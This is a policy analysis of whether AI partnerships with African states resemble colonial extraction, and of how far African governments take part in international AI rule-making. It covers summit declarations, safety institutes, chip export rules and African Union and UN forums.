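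The objection to the comparison is that African states are negotiating digital partnerships to advance their own plans for modernisation. Ajibona thinks AI nationalism describes this better than "a replay of nineteenth-century imperialism". Calling it colonialism reduces a complicated political economy to villains and victims, and could provoke a nationalist reaction or lead governments to withdraw from the technology.

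CIGI's *Negotiating Africa's Digital Partnerships amid Geopolitical Competition* provides some evidence for the bargaining. It draws on interviews with ministers, officials, executives and civil society groups in French- and English-speaking Africa. It describes people who understood the rivalry between the great powers and had innovative strategies for handling it, though they faced many constraints.

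But a relationship can be colonial even if both sides bargain. The caliph of Sokoto and Musinga of Rwanda bargained with Europeans too, and their realms still became part of European empires. To defend the distinction, Ajibona would need to show that African governments can now refuse a deal and bear the consequences. They often can, at least in the sense that they don't risk annexation by turning down a cloud contract.

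The fear of withdrawal seems less justified, at least for the writers who invoke Berlin. Mpedi and Ikalafeng want a common negotiating position, and the Nation writer wants foreign investment on better terms. All three want more of the negotiation that Ajibona recommends studying.

### Sovereignty without borders

*Flows Before Borders* (Gagliardone, 2026), a published lecture, does not discuss the Berlin Conference, but its examples are hard to reconcile with the idea of outsiders dividing up a passive continent. American and Chinese technology do not occupy separate zones. A technician at a Johannesburg data centre told Gagliardone that forty centimetres of concrete separate a Google facility from a Huawei one. South Africa, a democracy, uses Huawei's facial-recognition algorithms, while Ethiopia's leading private AI ventures worked with diaspora researchers in the United States and Europe.

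Gagliardone sees an opportunity in this, which he explains through "networked sovereignty", an idea adapted from the philosopher Achille Mbembe. Mbembe argues that networks and crossroads mattered more than borders in precolonial Africa. A modern example is the mobile operator Celtel, which in 2007 let customers in East and Central Africa cross borders without changing SIM cards, a decade before the EU did something similar. Researchers on African languages have also worked across borders, and some train models on whole families, such as the Nguni languages, because no single language has enough text. Colleagues in Europe told Gagliardone they had not considered doing this with the Romance languages.

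Gagliardone's most useful case for the extraction claim is South Africa's data policy. The 2021 draft opposed the dominance of foreign technology companies and stated that data generated in the country "shall be the property of South Africa". The final version, three years later, dropped nearly all of that and supported the free flow of data. Gagliardone accepts that corporate lobbying partly explains the change. But he thinks the draft was mistaken, because data is valuable only to someone with the capacity to use it, and the big companies would have enough data even without South Africa's. He would rather African states pool data for particular needs, such as health and farming, than claim ownership of all of it.

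If he is right, the comparison with rubber and minerals partly fails. Leopold's agents needed Congolese rubber, but AI companies may not need South African data very much. Withholding it would then give African governments little leverage, and Hlophe's minerals would give them more. The argument is less convincing for the cultural material that concerns Mpedi and Ikalafeng, because a company that wants to imitate Fela Kuti's music needs his recordings.

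The best reply to Gagliardone is that a Google data centre and the Huawei one next to it are both foreign-owned. The General Act promised traders of all nations equal access to the Congo basin, so the delegates in Berlin would have expected outsiders to work side by side. Some of Gagliardone's examples of African agency also depend on other people's systems. Afrofeminas, a chatbot that draws on African feminist writing, is a customised version of an existing model, and he concedes that the underlying model's biases remain. That model's owner could also change or withdraw it. He blames the end of another example, Celtel's roaming network, on political fragmentation and corporate greed.

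Gagliardone calls the political economy of generative AI "extractive and hard to defend", and describes "colonial supply chains" in which Kenyan content moderators do traumatic work for a fraction of what Europeans earn. He also points out that the moderators sued Meta and that Kenyan courts ruled against the company.

Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke, in Africa Is a Country's *The stories shaping Africa’s AI future* (2026), criticise both ways of thinking. The anti-colonial account shows that Africa is already part of the AI economy through its minerals, labour and data, but it can leave Africans without agency. People who appeal to sovereignty restore some agency, but too easily assume that the state will use it to free people. The Berlin comparison invites that assumption because it presents African governments as the party left out. In the Kenyan dispute over health data that Diphoko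 describes, a consumer group and other Kenyan campaigners opposed the programme, but Kenya's own Court of Appeal allowed it to continue.

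## How far are African states left out of making the rules for AI?

At least three African states have signed a text at every AI governance summit so far, but most African states have signed nothing at any of them.

### The summit lists

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries among the 28 represented at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The same three were among the 27 states whose ministers signed a statement in Seoul in May 2024 (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*). The day before, national leaders in Seoul had agreed a separate declaration, signed by ten countries and the European Union (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries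 attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). None of the ten is African (Han, *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration*, 2024).

Later summits were larger. The Paris list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) includes 58 states, seven of them African, and the African Union Commission. The New Delhi list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) includes 90 states, twelve of them African.

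| Text | States signing or represented | African states |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | 3: Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 | 0 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 | 3: Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 | 7: Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 | 12: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles, Tanzania |

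The number of African states signing the AI summit declarations quadrupled between Bletchley and New Delhi, but their share of all signatories rose only from 11% to 13%. Africa has 54 of the United Nations' 193 members, or 28%. At New Delhi, 22% of African states signed, compared with 56% of other states.

Fifteen African states have signed at least one of these texts, and 39 have signed none. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose cobalt is often cited in complaints about extraction, is one of the 39. Only Kenya and Rwanda took part in all four summits. Modern Diplomacy's complaint that a few English-speaking states stand in for the continent was accurate for Bletchley and Seoul, but it has become less accurate since, because English is not an official language in five of the twelve African countries that signed at New Delhi.

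A country's missing signature does not prove that it was shut out. About 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), so more than two dozen attended without signing. Nigeria and South Africa signed in Paris but are not on the New Delhi list, and it is unclear why. The United States and Britain did not sign in Paris, although both had considerable influence over AI.

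### The G7, the safety institutes and the UN's count

African states are scarcer in the smaller groups. In 2023 the G7, which has no African member, agreed guiding principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI through the Hiroshima AI Process. In May 2024 the process added a voluntary Friends Group through which other countries can support them. The group had 57 member countries in October 2025, including Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. A parallel group for companies and other organisations had more American technology firms than the Friends Group had African states.

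The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group had 66 members, counting the EU, when it met in Tokyo in March 2026, but only 34 attended. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records that nine countries sent ministers, none of them African. Cambodia and Laos sent ministers, so poverty alone does not explain who attended, though Tokyo is a much shorter trip for them.

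Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which governments founded in 2024 to develop ways of testing advanced models. The network has ten members and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to Britain's member body, the AI Security Institute (2026). Kenya's place in the network is probably worth more than a place in the Friends Group because Kenya joined at the start. It attended the first meeting, in San Francisco, where members agreed to develop a shared scientific framework for assessing risks, as reported in KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

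The most widely quoted measure of exclusion comes from a UN advisory body. For the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), it took seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and counted which countries were party to each. The sample consisted of:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and those of the G20 (both 2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
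- a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI
- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers
- the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

It found that 118 countries were party to none of the seven, including 48 of the 54 in the UN's African Group. The figures were 44 of 54 for Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 for Latin America and the Caribbean, one of 23 for Eastern Europe and none of 29 for the group of Western states. Africa was the most excluded region, though not by a wide margin over Asia and the Pacific.

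The choice of initiatives affects these numbers. In the report's sample, only the G7 members were party to all seven initiatives, but no other country could have been, because one of the seven was the G7's own statement. The sample also left out two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which African states helped adopt. The count is good evidence about the groups in which rich countries have made much of their AI policy, but it does not cover all international rule-making.

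The count of 48 African states outside every initiative is also becoming outdated. Adding the Paris and New Delhi texts to the sample would reduce it to at most 39. That is a real change in two years, though signing a summit declaration is the easiest way to participate.

### Chips and data centres

Estimates usually put Africa's share of the world's data-centre capacity below 1%, although nearly a fifth of the world's people live there. The figure includes data centres that store bank records and host websites, so Africa's share of AI computing is probably smaller still. Modern Diplomacy reports that only 32 countries have the infrastructure for advanced AI and that almost none of them are African.

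Other governments' decisions can affect how quickly this changes. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips. The top tier consisted of 18 close allies, none of them African, whose companies faced few limits. Most African states were in the middle tier, where each country could import roughly 50,000 chips up to 2027. Companies could apply for authorisation to exceed that limit, and small orders did not count towards it. A few African states under American arms embargoes, such as Libya, Somalia and Sudan, were in the bottom tier, where the United States would normally refuse a licence.

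For most of the continent, the middle-tier limit would have mattered less than the price of the chips. In 2025, the company Cassava Technologies announced one of the largest African projects, with about 12,000 Nvidia chips across five countries. Still, the United States had ranked every African government without negotiating with any of them.

The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The administration turned instead to deals with individual governments, and in July it ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications. African buyers avoided the formal limit, but their access now depended more on what each government could offer Washington.

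Pax Silica, an American-led group founded in December 2025, is the nearest thing to a compute club. Its members cooperate on semiconductors, critical minerals, energy and AI infrastructure. Seven countries signed its founding declaration, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026). None of them seems to be African. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) names 21 of the 24 members the group had in June, and none is African. In November, ten countries signed a further declaration on preventing the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports signatories from the Gulf and Asia, including Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India, but none from Africa.

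Some African states have joined a looser arrangement linked to Pax Silica. *Morocco Joins US-Led AI Opportunity Partnership Amid Washington-Beijing Tech Rivalry* (Faouzi, 2026) reports that Morocco and Mauritius were among 19 countries that endorsed the American-led AI Opportunity Partnership in September 2026, bringing the total to 54. They committed to "pro-innovation" regulation and to aligning their AI supply chains with those of the United States and the Pax Silica economies. The State Department said the 19 countries had "aligned with the American tech stack" and presented this as a gain for American firms looking for suppliers and open markets. The partnership may bring Morocco investment, but endorsing it did not make Morocco a member of Pax Silica.

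Belonging to the American group also offers limited protection. The National reports that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce forced the AI company Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models. The order covered British and Japanese users as well as Kenyan ones. Most countries therefore depend on decisions made in Washington, and Africa is an extreme case.

### African and UN forums

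African governments have also been writing AI policy together. In July 2024, the African Union endorsed a Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which calls on members to build their own data, skills and computing capacity and to take common positions abroad. In April 2025, Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, which produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and its proposal for a $60 billion fund for infrastructure, research and new companies. Governments outside Africa took some notice. The Paris statement's signatories acknowledged the African Union's strategy and looked forward to the Kigali summit. Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco were also among the nine founders of the Paris summit's platform for public-interest AI, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *AI Action Summit* (2025).

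African states have seats at the UN by right. The advisory body that counted the excluded countries also recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue open to every member state. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

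The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank, argues in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (May 2026) that the many high-level AI meetings of recent years have sidelined developing countries' priorities. It wants the UN panel and dialogue to bring the separate processes together. But the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, does not want the UN in that role. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

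China has offered African governments another forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization (Waico). At least nine African states are founding signatories: Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal and South Africa. Four of them (Algeria, Cameroon, Congo and Lesotho) have signed none of the summit texts. But most of the strongest AI powers have not joined Waico. The Asset's *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* reports that only four members, China, Brazil, Russia and Malaysia, rank in the top 30 of a leading index of national AI capacity.

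### Does a seat bring influence?

Chiara Spiniello (2026) thinks that counting participants misses much of the problem. In *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, she asks how the African Union can influence rules when participation is formally broad but a few powers still control infrastructure, agendas and concepts. She starts from *Digital Empires*, in which the legal scholar Anu Bradford describes three centres of digital power: American companies, the Chinese state and European regulation. Spiniello accepts that these centres explain why decisions in Washington, Beijing or Brussels affect people elsewhere, but objects that this account presents everyone outside them mainly as recipients of other people's rules or equipment.

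Infrastructure matters in this argument because purchasing decisions, technical standards and the cost of switching suppliers, along with laws, help determine how people use a technology and which rules have any effect abroad. A ministry that keeps its records on a foreign company's cloud may have the right to set stricter conditions, but it will struggle to enforce them if it cannot afford to leave. According to Modern Diplomacy, George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now works for OpenAI, told the New Delhi summit that countries faced a choice between American and Chinese systems. He had a reason to present the choice that way, since he was promoting the American ones, but a country that accepts it has few options left to negotiate over.

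The New Delhi Declaration is good evidence for Spiniello's argument. It had more African signatories than any earlier summit text, and it addressed what many of them wanted, including affordable access to computing. But it required very little of the countries with chips to share. The signatories only "take note" of a voluntary, non-binding charter on spreading AI resources, and nobody promised any chips. The American export rule, which could have limited how many chips African states bought, was never on a summit agenda.

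By the same reasoning, states that stayed out of the New Delhi summit may have lost little. The number of signatures on a non-binding declaration is a weak measure of influence. The summits could still matter more than their declarations, because officials meet there and later rules often borrow earlier wording. A government that is absent when others agree on that wording may find it hard to change later.

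Spiniello's description fits the UN in Geneva better than the summits. Participation at the UN is formally broad, but most African states are not even among the signatories at the summits. The older complaint about absence therefore still applies to much of the continent, and winning a seat would expose the problem she describes.

She proposes that African states coordinate their positions before negotiations reach their final stages. She reads the African Union's AI strategy together with its data policy framework, a declaration on freedom of expression and a convention on cybersecurity and personal data. This gives governments shared principles to bring to a negotiation, but agreement among 55 members can be slow. They adopted the cybersecurity convention in 2014, but it didn't get the fifteen ratifications it needed to enter into force until 2023, whereas AI companies now release new models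 every few months.

### Have African governments asked for more?

Vikramaditya Shrivastava, a geopolitical analyst, blames African leaders as much as technology companies for the continent's absence from AI rule-making. Writing in Modern Diplomacy in February 2026, he argues that these leaders treat AI as a distant luxury and rarely demand a place at summits or in drafting the rules. When technology companies arrive, he says, governments negotiate telecoms and mining contracts instead of research centres.

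The diplomatic record only weakly supports the claim that African states are left out. Zambia's and Sweden's ambassadors to the UN led the negotiations on the 2024 Global Digital Compact, in which governments first committed themselves to the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, the two most inclusive forums on AI. South Africa used its 2025 G20 presidency to set up a task force on AI and data governance, although the United States then boycotted the leaders' summit in Johannesburg. The Kigali summit and the African Union's strategy also came before Shrivastava's article.

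*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (International Telecommunication Union, 2025) describes African participants at the ITU's meetings who insisted that inclusion was not optional. They called for regional computing centres, investment in skills, and funding for African developers. The report also sets out a proposal for a single African digital market for AI. The participants did not necessarily speak for governments, so this is weaker evidence than the Zambian example.

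Shrivastava is more persuasive about what governments do at home. The Global Index on Responsible AI found that 79.5% of its governance indicators in Africa had no supporting legal framework, according to Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026). Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) likewise finds that most AI policy initiatives are in high-income countries and describes African engagement as recent. A government without a domestic AI policy has little to defend in international negotiations and little reason to send a minister.

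His criticism also fits some governments much better than others. Kenya took part in all four summits and belongs to the Friends Group, the safety network and Waico. Most of the 39 states without a summit signature have taken part in far less, and many have small foreign ministries, wars or debts that compete with AI for attention. The Friends Group is voluntary and has been recruiting in the Global South, but only three African states had joined by October 2025. At least some of the absence is therefore a choice, though it is hard to know from outside whether those governments were indifferent or saw little to gain.
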